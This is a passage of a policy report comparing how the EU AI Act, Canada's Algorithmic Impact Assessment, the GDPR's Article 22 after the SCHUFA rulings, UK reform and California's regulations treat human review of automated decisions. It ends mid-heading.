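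CDT Europe also wants any system that materially influences decisions to stay in the high-risk class, even if it appears to meet one of the four exemption conditions. The draft is unclear about this because it treats meeting one condition as enough for exemption, with no separate assessment of risk, but also requires providers to interpret the conditions in light of the rule on material influence.

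The main drawback of the Act's design is that a system whose reviewer catches most of its errors is in the same class as one whose reviewer misses most of them. Deployers would have a regulatory reason to pay for a better reviewer only if authorities enforced Article 14 by checking reviewers' results.

BSA argues that, under product safety law, AI should not count as a safety component if a human reviews its output and it cannot directly act on or control the systems it analyses. This is partly persuasive, since software that only reports worn lift cables to an engineer cannot make the lift fall. But if the engineer has stopped inspecting cables because the software usually finds the worn ones, a missed cable still puts passengers in danger. BSA's test would be safe only if the engineer would have found the worn cable anyway. The Act's definition covers any component whose failure endangers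 people, with no exception for components whose output a person reviews.

Borak (2026) reports in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that other business groups are concerned that the draft as a whole could put too many systems, including general-purpose AI, in the high-risk class.

The case for lowering a system's risk class because of human oversight is strongest when one organisation both builds and uses the system. A public agency could log every decision and show after a year that its staff catch most of the system's errors. Good oversight would help the agency meet the Act's separate requirement that the remaining risks be acceptable, but the system would still be high-risk.

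The Commission can add an exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some systems on the Annex III list pose no significant risk, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. It could therefore exempt systems whose human reviewers have a proven record, but someone would first have to collect the evidence.

### Final guidelines and application dates

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification. The draft came out in May, and the consultation closed on 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), published on 12 November, still relied on the draft.

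The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet either, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), six days before the first of these duties would have taken effect.

| Route into the high-risk class | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
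| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Product safety law in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly due to late technical standards for complying with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one, on quality management, had appeared by then. The new dates are fixed, however, and do not depend on the remaining standards being ready, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

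High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from these rules until their design changes significantly. According to the compliance company Modulos, such systems must still comply by 2 August 2030 if a public authority uses them. Private deployers have no such deadline, so a CV-screening tool that goes on sale in November 2027 may never come under Article 14 at a private employer if its design does not change significantly.

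## Canada's impact assessment: points for automation, override and reversibility

Canada gives its federal departments some credit for human control of a system, though less than it first appears, while the EU gives companies none for having a person review a high-risk system's output. Before a Canadian department uses software to help decide who gets a benefit or a visa, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers earn points, and the total puts the system in one of four impact levels. The level determines what the department has to do, including whether a human must make the final decision.

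The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the assessment for systems that departments have developed or bought since April 2020. The Secretariat, which oversees the management of the federal government, also maintains the questionnaire.

### Partly automated decisions

A department must complete the assessment even when an official makes the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to any system that helps, even slightly, to make an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The department must therefore assess a program that summarises a benefits claim for the official deciding it, or one that picks which job applicants to interview.

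A program needs no assessment if it does not take over any human judgment, for example if it only checks that an applicant has filled in every box or applies an age limit set out in a regulation. Email spam filters are also outside the directive, even if they delete messages with no human involvement. A few institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency, are exempt under their own legislation.

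The human role therefore has little influence on whether the directive applies. It matters mainly through the score.

### From points to levels

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information, account for 55 of the risk points, the largest share. Another 52 are for 20 questions about the impact of the decision, including how far the system automates it and whether its effects are reversible.

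A system's level depends on its risk score as a percentage of 169. A score of up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

A department reduces its risk score by 15% if it earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which means at least 62. It gets no reduction if it earns fewer.

Suppose a system has 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it in Level III. With 61 mitigation points, its score stays at 90. With 62, its score falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and it drops to Level II.

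Even the full deduction lowers a system's level only if its original risk score is fairly close to the boundary below it, which means between 26% and about 29%, between 51% and about 59%, or between 76% and about 88%. A system that scores 65%, for example, stays in Level III however good its safeguards are.

Because the deduction is a percentage, it also takes the most points off the riskiest systems. A system with 40 risk points loses 6, while one with 140 loses 21 and drops from Level IV to Level III. This might be reasonable if safeguards removed a fixed share of the risk, but a system gets the deduction for the same 62 points whether or not its safeguards address its main dangers.

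### The employment insurance system

The human role can contribute little to a score, as one completed assessment shows. Canada's employment insurance programme pays people who have lost their jobs, and officers recalculate a claim when new information arrives, such as a record from an employer. There have been about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the employment department developed a machine learning model that predicts whether a recalculation will raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the files where the model predicts no change and give officers the rest.

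Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists these answers about the role of humans and the possibility of undoing a decision:

| Question | Answer | Points | Type of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far does the system automate the decision? | Partly | 2 | Risk |
| Does it make decisions that need judgment or discretion? | No | 0 | Risk |
| Are the effects reversible? | Reversible | 1 | Risk |
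| Can clients challenge the decision? | Yes | 2 | Mitigation |
| Can a human override the system? | Yes | 2 | Mitigation |
| Does the department log overrides? | Yes | 1 | Mitigation |

The system received 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, and a matching edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. The risk score was therefore 24%, which is Level I. The mitigation score was 63%, which was too low for the deduction because the department needed 37 points.

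Data accounted for 18 of the 30 risk points. Using several data sources added 4 points, while partly automating a decision about someone's income added 2.

The power to override had no effect on the result. Without the override and the log, the department would have had 26 mitigation points, and the system would still have been in Level I. Reaching 37 points would not have lowered the level either, because Level I is the lowest.

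Under the older version, override could change a system's score only if the department had 35 or 36 mitigation points from other measures. For a system with 70 risk points, or 56%, the two points for override would then secure the deduction and lower the score to 59.5, or 47%, which is Level II. But a department could also get the deduction without override. A department with no override, no log and no way for clients to challenge decisions would lose only 5 of the 46 mitigation points and could still reach 41.

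The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) removes the separate question about the ability to override, keeps the questions about logging overrides and challenging decisions, and adds one about training staff to recognise automation bias. These are better questions, because a system can have an override that nobody uses. But the tool still has no question about how long officials have for each case or how many of the system's errors they catch.

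The revised text also does not include a question about opting out. The closest question is whether people could suffer if the department did not use the system on their case, which is almost the opposite concern.

### When "partial automation" means closing the file

The employment department's answers also show how much the assessment depends on an accurate description of the human role. The department chose "partial automation", which the questionnaire defines as supporting an officer with recommendations, intermediate decisions or other outputs. This describes the files that go to an officer. But if the department closes a file because the model predicts no change, the model has in effect decided that case, and on the OECD's scale the human is out of the loop. The questionnaire offers only full and partial automation, so a system that handles some files alone and passes the others to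 an officer fits neither option well.

As safeguards, staff check a random sample of the "no change" files, and an officer recalculates the benefit if a client asks about the file. These checks make an error easier to reverse, but only if the file is in the sample or the client suspects something is wrong. Someone who was owed slightly more money may never find out. At Level I, the department did not have to notify claimants that it was using an automated system.

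According to the department, the model is 90% accurate at identifying "no change" claims. If this means that 90% of the files with that label need no change, about 100 of every 1,000 closed files would contain a wrong benefit amount before any spot checks. If it means that the model finds 90% of all claims that need no change, the number of wrong closed files cannot be worked out from this figure. The department acknowledges that, in the worst case, the model labels a claim "no change" when the person is entitled to a higher benefit. It still rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact".

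The department's explanation of why the effects are reversible and brief is unhelpful. It is the same paragraph about reducing the backlog that the department used to answer five other questions, and it does not mention reversal.

### What each level requires of humans

A system's level matters here mainly because it determines whether a human has to decide. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, shows the rules from 2023 alongside proposed changes.

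| | Levels I and II | Levels III and IV |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 text | The system may decide without direct human involvement. | The process must include specific points for human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. |
| 2024 draft | As before, but humans take part in quality assurance and can override decisions. | As before, and humans also review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and can override it. |

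Human involvement still increases with the impact level under the current rules, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat notes in its questionnaire instructions.

The draft would also have departments record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use the records to correct problems. The records could eventually provide evidence of whether human review works, but the number of overrides alone would not be enough. A low number could mean either that the system is accurate or that officials approve whatever it recommends. To tell which, a department would need something like the employment department's random checks.

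### A circular rule

A system's impact level depends partly on the human role in the decision, which the level itself determines. This can leave a department with no stable answer. Suppose full automation adds three more points than partial automation, and a partly automated system has 84 risk points. That is just under 50%, so the system is in Level II and the department may automate the decision fully. If it does, the system gets 87 points, or 51%, and moves to Level III, where a human must make the final decision. The decision is then only partly automated, so the score returns to 84.

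The Secretariat has a rule that partly prevents this. Carrying out the measures required at a level does not lower it, so a department with a Level III system cannot add the required official and immediately claim Level II. The level changes only when the department completes a new assessment, but departments must complete one at the start of the design phase and another before launch. If the plan was for full automation and an official now makes the final decision, the accurate answer in the second assessment is "partial", which may be enough to remove the requirement for the official.

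This loop affects only systems very close to a boundary, but the 15% deduction creates a similar problem for many more. The system with 90 risk points needs a human to make the final decision unless good mitigation moves it from Level III to Level II. That mitigation may include training officials about automation bias and logging their overrides. The department could therefore earn the deduction partly by preparing its officials to question the system, and then let the system decide without them.

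The deduction is defensible because mitigation also includes testing data for bias, keeping audit trails and giving clients a way to challenge decisions. A department that does all this well may have a system safe enough to act alone. But some safeguards work only if a person looks at each case, and a department should not keep the credit for those after removing the person. The 2024 draft partly fixes this, because staff would keep the power to override at every level. However, they would not have to look at any particular decision before it took effect, so many errors might be discovered only when a client complained.

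### Unknown answers and self-assessment

Departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department that does not know whether it logs overrides gets no credit for logging them. But it has the opposite effect for risk questions, since a department that does not know whether a decision is reversible would record it as "reversible".

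Missing information can lower a system's level. Suppose a system would have 90 risk points if the department knew everything about it, but 10 of those points depend on facts that nobody has established. The department would give it 80 points, or 47%, which would put it in Level II without any deduction.

The instruction applies to both assessments, including the second, which is done shortly before the system starts affecting people. This weakens the best defence of the instruction, which is that much is unknown when a project starts and the second assessment can correct the first. Giving unknown risks the highest score would encourage departments to investigate them. The 2025 text does let departments answer "unsure" to a few questions, including whether the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination.

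A broader weakness is that the assessment relies on a department's own answers. In *AI Governance on the Ground* (World Privacy Forum), Kaye (2024) compares the Canadian process with tools from Dubai and Ghana that also turn self-assessments into numbers, and warns that such scores can create new risks if they contain errors or people misinterpret them. The Secretariat sets each question's points by judging its importance relative to the other questions. The score therefore reflects judgments about priorities, and a score of 53% does not mean that a system is twice as dangerous as one with 26%.

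Benoit Deshaies, who helps run the process at the Secretariat, told Kaye that the quality of assessments varies but has improved. IT departments often completed early assessments, and Deshaies suggested that technical staff may lack the legal and social knowledge to judge a system's effects.

AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for going beyond a questionnaire, with stronger human oversight, continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases for advanced AI in government. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Gaps in the department's knowledge would then count against the system, whereas in the questionnaire an unknown risk counts in its favour.

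Outside experts can catch mistakes in an assessment. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* requires reviewers to say whether the documents support the department's answers and whether any discrepancy points to a different level. But the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires a review only from Level II upwards, so a department that underestimates its risks enough to reach Level I does not have to undergo the review that might have caught the error.

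The employment insurance system was about three risk points short of Level II, so it needed no peer review. A reviewer could have caught a contradiction in the department's answers. The department stated that the system connects to other IT systems, which added 4 risk points, but also that it uses information within a closed system with no connections to any other, which earned a mitigation point. Correcting either answer would have left the system in Level I, but the contradiction suggests that nobody had compared the answers carefully.

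Anyone can spot that contradiction, because departments must publish their assessments. William Tao is an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, and Kaye describes the immigration department's assessments as the main public source of information about the automated systems that affect his clients. Tao has criticised the process, and was surprised when the department released an analysis of one of its sorting tools alongside the assessment. The analysis helped lawyers discover that an applicant's travel history and country of origin affect how the department categorises applications.

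## The SCHUFA ruling: when a credit score counts as an automated decision

The human role changes a system's score by a few points in Canada's assessment, but it can determine whether Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies at all. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes about people on its own. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) applied it to a case in which one company calculated a credit score and another refused the loan.

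### What Article 22 restricts

Under the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if three conditions are met. There must be a decision about a person, it must be "based solely on automated processing" (which includes profiling), and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

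The CJEU treats Article 22(1) of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle on solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, although its wording, a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, sounds like an opt-out. Organisations must therefore obey it even if nobody objects, which protects people who never learn that an automated system was used to refuse them.

An organisation may still automate a decision fully in three situations:

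- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The CJEU expects national laws that authorise automated decisions to include the same rights. Organisations must also give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

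A human reviewer can therefore step in before or after the decision, as Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*. Proper review beforehand takes the case outside the prohibition, while review afterwards is a safeguard that the affected person has to request. If software refuses a loan application under the contract exception, the applicant can demand human review. Article 22 gives no such right if a bank employee properly considered the application before refusing it.

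Levitina also sees an incentive for companies not to tell people about the software. A company that adds a human reviewer may argue that it no longer has to disclose the automated part of the process. Applicants who don't know about the software are unlikely to ask whether the review was genuine.

The GDPR does not specify how much the reviewer must do, whereas California's rules define human involvement. European data protection authorities adopted guidelines on this in 2018, which *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority (AEPD), quotes. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply automatic profiles without influencing the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

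### A refused loan and a score of 85.96%

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics, assumes they will behave as the group has, and passes the resulting score to banks and other businesses.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score (85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023) and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret as business information. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whether to offer contracts.

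OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the third condition, the effect on the applicant, the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded on 7 December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision where a third party draws strongly on it to establish, carry out or end a contract.

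The CJEU looked for human involvement in the scoring, where there was none, and considered the bank's behaviour only as evidence of the score's effect. A bank employee's signature on every refusal would therefore not take SCHUFA's score outside Article 22, but the score might fall outside it if employees often lent to people with poor scores.

The ruling sets no percentage for "strongly", and the refusal rate alone can mislead. Suppose 1,000 people with insufficient scores apply to a bank, which refuses 970 of them. Its staff may never look beyond the score, or they may check every applicant's payslips and find that 970 cannot afford the loan. The refusal rate among low scorers whose other documents support their application is more informative. If the bank refuses nearly all of them too, its staff are probably relying on the score.

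### Closing the gap between scorer and lender

If the score had counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, OQ could have received no explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would not have had to give her the information required for Article 22 decisions. The bank might have had to provide that information if its refusal was automated, but lenders generally don't have it. The CJEU wanted to prevent companies from avoiding Article 22 by dividing the work in this way. Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the credit agency rather than just on the lender.

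The main objection is that a credit agency cannot know in advance whether its score will count as a decision. One bank might refuse everyone below a threshold, while another treats the same score as one factor among several. Employers and insurers also use credit scores. Genicot points out that the agency must inform people before it processes their data, and so before it knows how a client will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and notes that US law already requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers regardless of how anyone uses them.

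An agency could reduce this uncertainty by asking its customers how they use scores and using its contracts to forbid automatic cut-offs. But it would struggle to check whether a bank's staff really considered anything besides the score. Genicot's proposal would be easier to apply, although it would also cover scores that barely affected the outcome. The AI Act already takes a similar approach when it assigns a risk class to credit-scoring software.

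Neither company's staff can easily fix both the score and the loan decision, so an applicant may need to contest both. The agency's staff can correct a false repayment record and recalculate the score, but only the bank's staff can grant the loan, and they may be unable to tell whether the score is wrong.

The CJEU also left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was legal. Under the CJEU's interpretation, such scoring is prohibited unless an exception applies. The only German provision that might have authorised it regulated the use of scores, not their production, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with EU law.

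### Later rulings and enforcement

The CJEU ruled on credit scores again on 27 February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused a customer because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, the court reaffirmed that calculating the score was an automated decision, even though the phone company might be considered the ultimate decision-maker.

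The new ruling was mainly about what the agency has to explain. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of the judgment, states that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the agency used and how. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result could be appropriate, but handing over the algorithm would not be enough. If the agency believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer can see. Under this ruling, SCHUFA would find it hard to defend its blanket appeal to business secrecy in OQ's case.

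Regulators have begun to apply the SCHUFA judgment. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority considered the case of an energy supplier that confirmed a customer's online application, then rejected it about a minute later. The supplier had used a score from the credit agency KSV1870, and no human took part in the rejection. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the authority reached different conclusions about the supplier and KSV1870.

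The supplier could rely on the contract exception, because it was deciding whether to enter into a contract with the customer. KSV1870 had no contract with the customer, no consent and no law authorising the score, so it could not rely on any exception. The authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating scores about this customer for use in automated decisions unless the customer consents. Both companies had also failed to give enough information.

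The supplier was therefore allowed to automate its decision, but KSV1870 was not allowed to supply the score for it. The supplier could keep using such scores by asking customers to consent to the scoring, or by having an employee genuinely weigh the score alongside other evidence.

Companies can be fined for poor explanations even when the automated decision itself is not at issue. In September 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 for answering questions about automatic credit card refusals with boilerplate, datenschutz notizen reports. SCHUFA has since simplified its score and opened free online accounts where people can see their data and current score. PwC Legal connects these changes to concerns that grew after the two CJEU rulings.

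### How regulators test human involvement

The EDPS presumes that a decision is automated where staff rely heavily on a system, but this is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law. One of its examples is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) turns the advice into a self-assessment for EU institutions. The Dutch authority, the AP, consulted on a longer set of questions in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). These documents and the AEPD's guidance suggest five questions to ask about a reviewer.

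- Time: how many cases does the reviewer decide in a day, and how long do they spend on each? The AEPD imagines someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day. Over eight hours, that is 21 pages a minute. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during oversight.
- Information: can the reviewer see facts that the system ignored, and ask for more? In one of the AP examples, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment.
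- Competence: could the reviewer judge the case without the system? For an automated diagnosis, the AEPD expects a health professional from the relevant specialty. The EDPS recommends periodically testing how well operators decide without the system's help.
- Authority: can the reviewer change the outcome before it takes effect, and without being punished for it? A prison officer who carries out a judge's parole decision cannot change the decision or the risk prediction behind it, so the AEPD would not count the officer as a reviewer.
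- Records: can the organisation show which outcomes reviewers changed, and whether they were right to? The EDPS recommends recording every override and auditing a sample of decisions, for example 10%, that includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

Reviewers' formal authority may have little effect if their organisation wants a particular result. The AP describes an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. The AEPD warns about limits on how many decisions staff may dispute, and about organisations that have invested so much in a system that nobody feels free to question it.

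More information does not always improve a review. The AP acknowledges that people bring their own biases to the extra facts, and that asking for more details can burden the person affected. An organisation would have to check whether its reviewers' changes make decisions more accurate.

The most useful suggestion on the EDPS checklist may be to plant errors among real cases and record how reviewers respond. This measures the catch rate directly. If an agency planted 50 wrong refusals and its reviewers corrected 15, the catch rate would be 30%, well below the break-even point in the first section's example. The planted cases must not affect real people, and reviewers may be more careful if they know they are being tested.

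None of the three authorities sets a minimum review time or catch rate. The EDPS says that its checklist is not a formal test of compliance, and the AP calls its document a tool rather than a checklist. An organisation could therefore answer all five questions and still not know whether a court would consider its reviewers' involvement meaningful.

### Rejected applicants in recruitment

The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found a common failure of human involvement in employers' use of recruitment software. The software scores each applicant's suitability, and hiring managers select people for the next stage. Most employers believed they were using the tools for decision support, but evidence in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* indicates that in practice they were using them to make solely automated decisions.

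In the ICO's case study, software rates job applicants red, amber or green. The manager can read everyone's answers and is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. The same recruitment round can therefore include both automated decisions and genuine human ones.

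Average review times can hide this. Suppose a manager spends five minutes on each of 40 green applications, one minute on each of 60 amber ones and five seconds on each of 100 red ones. The average is about 80 seconds, but half of the applicants got only five seconds. An employer would need to look at the times for rejected applicants separately.

People also help design these tools, for example by choosing how much weight to give adaptability. The ICO does not count this as meaningful involvement in a hiring decision, because it happens long before anyone applies and cannot change the result for a particular applicant.

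Employers can either have a person genuinely consider every applicant or accept that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards the law requires. The first option removes much of the time saving that makes the software attractive. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

### The UK reform

The second option became easier in February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, which had kept the EU's wording after Brexit. Mondaq's *UK data reform becomes reality* describes the result as permission with safeguards. An employer no longer needs consent, contractual necessity or specific legal authority to reject applicants automatically, unless it uses sensitive data such as health information or relies on one particular legal ground for processing.

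The company must still tell applicants about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A company now gains less by naming a token reviewer, because doing so avoids only these safeguards, not a prohibition. It may still be tempted, since handling thousands of objections costs money.

The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is relevant to most suitability scores. With Parliament's approval, the government can also make regulations that specify when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. These could give employers certainty, but the government could also use them to approve a type of review without anyone checking how well it works.

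The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, their decisions are not entirely automated if a human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who has ten seconds to object and never does might satisfy this test, but a hiring manager who did the same would probably fail the test for employers.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

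The EU has been considering its own changes as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's duties. The campaign group EDRi thought the European Commission's original proposal would weaken Article 22, and in *The Digital Omnibus* it welcomed a draft from the member states that dropped the change. The EDPB and EDPS, which represent the national data protection authorities and the EU institutions' supervisor, asked in a joint opinion for the proposal to be clarified (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

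The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but clarifies the contract exception. Under the compromise, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. An online lender could then rely on the exception even if its staff could assess applications by hand. The lender would still have to provide human intervention on request, so some human review would move from before the decision to after it.

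The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until both institutions adopt a final text, Article 22 continues to apply as the CJEU interpreted it in SCHUFA.

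## California's rules on automated decisions: opting out or appealing to a human

The EU prohibits many fully automated decisions even if nobody objects. California allows them, but businesses must often let people opt out beforehand or appeal to a human afterwards. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) set out these rules. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. That deadline still stood on 2 December, according to the law firm Taft's *Reminder* (2026).

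### Which decisions the rules cover

The rules apply to technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
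- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Suppose a large rental company uses software to score prospective tenants. The rules apply if an employee just clicks "refuse" for everyone who scores below a threshold, but not if the employee reads each score alongside the applicant's payslips and references and is free to accept someone with a low score.

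Like the European tests of human involvement, this definition covers information and authority. It covers competence only in part, because the reviewer has to understand the software's output but not necessarily tenants' finances. Like the EU AI Act, it sets no minimum review time.

The decision must also be "significant", meaning that it gives or denies someone financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Work includes hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. Advertising does not count. The rules do not cover government agencies because California's privacy act regulates businesses, so a benefits office could use the same kind of software without offering an opt-out.

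Human involvement also affects a system's risk class. The agency treats using this technology for a significant decision as a "significant risk" to privacy, so the business must complete a risk assessment before it starts (or by the end of 2027 for existing uses). A qualifying reviewer removes this reason for an assessment, whereas adding a reviewer does not change a system's class under the EU AI Act. An assessment may still be needed for other reasons. For example, an employer that infers its workers' reliability from systematic observation needs one whether or not a human reviews the results.

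### Opting out before the decision

The rental company must give applicants a notice before or when it collects the information it plans to score. The notice explains what the software is for, which kinds of information affect its output, how the company uses that output, and how the company would make the decision for an applicant who opts out. If an employee takes part in the decision but their role doesn't meet the standard for human involvement, the notice must describe that role.

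An applicant who wants to avoid the software goes through these steps:

1. The applicant sends a request. The company must offer at least two ways to do this, and if it deals with people online, one must be a form linked from the notice. A cookie banner is not enough.
2. The applicant identifies the application. The company may ask for the details it needs to find it, but may not require an account or proof of identity.
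3. The company stops. If it has not yet processed the applicant's information with the software, it must not start.
4. The company decides by its alternative process, and gives the applicant a way to confirm that the opt-out went through.

The company then has to wait at least 12 months before asking the applicant to accept the software after all.

An opt-out is much less effective once the software has started. The company has up to 15 business days to stop, and the opt-out provisions do not require it to reconsider a decision it has already made or to leave a minimum interval between the notice and the decision. If the software scores applications as soon as they arrive, the applicant has to notice and use the opt-out link before submitting.

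It is also unclear how different the alternative process has to be. The rules cover software that replaces a human decision, but not the same software when a qualifying reviewer decides. The company could therefore argue that it may still score people who opt out, as long as an employee properly considers each score. That would satisfy some applicants, but not those who object to the scoring itself.

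### Appealing to a human instead

The company does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The company chooses which of the two to offer, so an applicant cannot insist on an opt-out.

The reviewer must meet much the same standard as for human involvement before a decision, and must also consider anything the applicant submits to support the appeal. The company must explain how to appeal and make it easy, but for an appeal it must verify the applicant's identity. It has 10 business days to confirm that it received the appeal and 45 calendar days to respond, which it can extend to 90 if it explains why.

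An appeal can reverse a decision, but how much that helps depends on what has happened in the meantime. An applicant who wins after 45 days may find someone else living in the flat, because the appeal provisions do not require the company to keep it free. Automation bias may also sway the reviewer, who has to analyse the software's output and so sees its recommendation. If the applicant opts out instead, the employee who decides need not see a score.

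Appeals are likely to cost the company less than involving a human from the start. If it has 10,000 applicants, refuses 3,000 and hears appeals from a tenth of those, its staff review 300 cases instead of 10,000. An opt-out could also be cheap if few people used it, but as Taft points out, the company would in practice have to maintain a workable process that doesn't use the technology.

### Decisions with neither an opt-out nor an appeal

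Two further exceptions matter mainly to employers, and neither requires an appeal to a human.

| Decision | Must the business offer an opt-out or an appeal? |
|---|---|
| Lending, housing, healthcare | Yes, one of them |
| Promotion, demotion, suspension, dismissal | Yes, one of them |
| Awarding diplomas, suspending or expelling students | Yes, one of them |
| Hiring, admission to a course | No, if the business uses the software only to assess the person's ability to do the job or course |
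| Assigning work, setting pay | No, if the business uses the software only for this |

Both exceptions also require that the software work for the business's purpose and not unlawfully discriminate. The rules set no minimum accuracy, so software that rejects many good candidates might still count as working for an employer who only needs to fill ten posts from 2,000 applications.

A job applicant can therefore be rejected without a human looking at the application, and without a right to request human review. The applicant still gets the notice and can request an explanation of how the software reached its result. UK law, by contrast, now permits most automated rejections but gives applicants a right to human intervention.

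Mondaq's *California Just Expanded Regulation Of Workplace AI Beyond CCPA ADMT* (2026) describes a separate law, the No Robo Bosses Act, that requires human review when employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. The law applies from 1 July 2027 and also covers public employers, but it does not help rejected job applicants.

### How the definition narrowed

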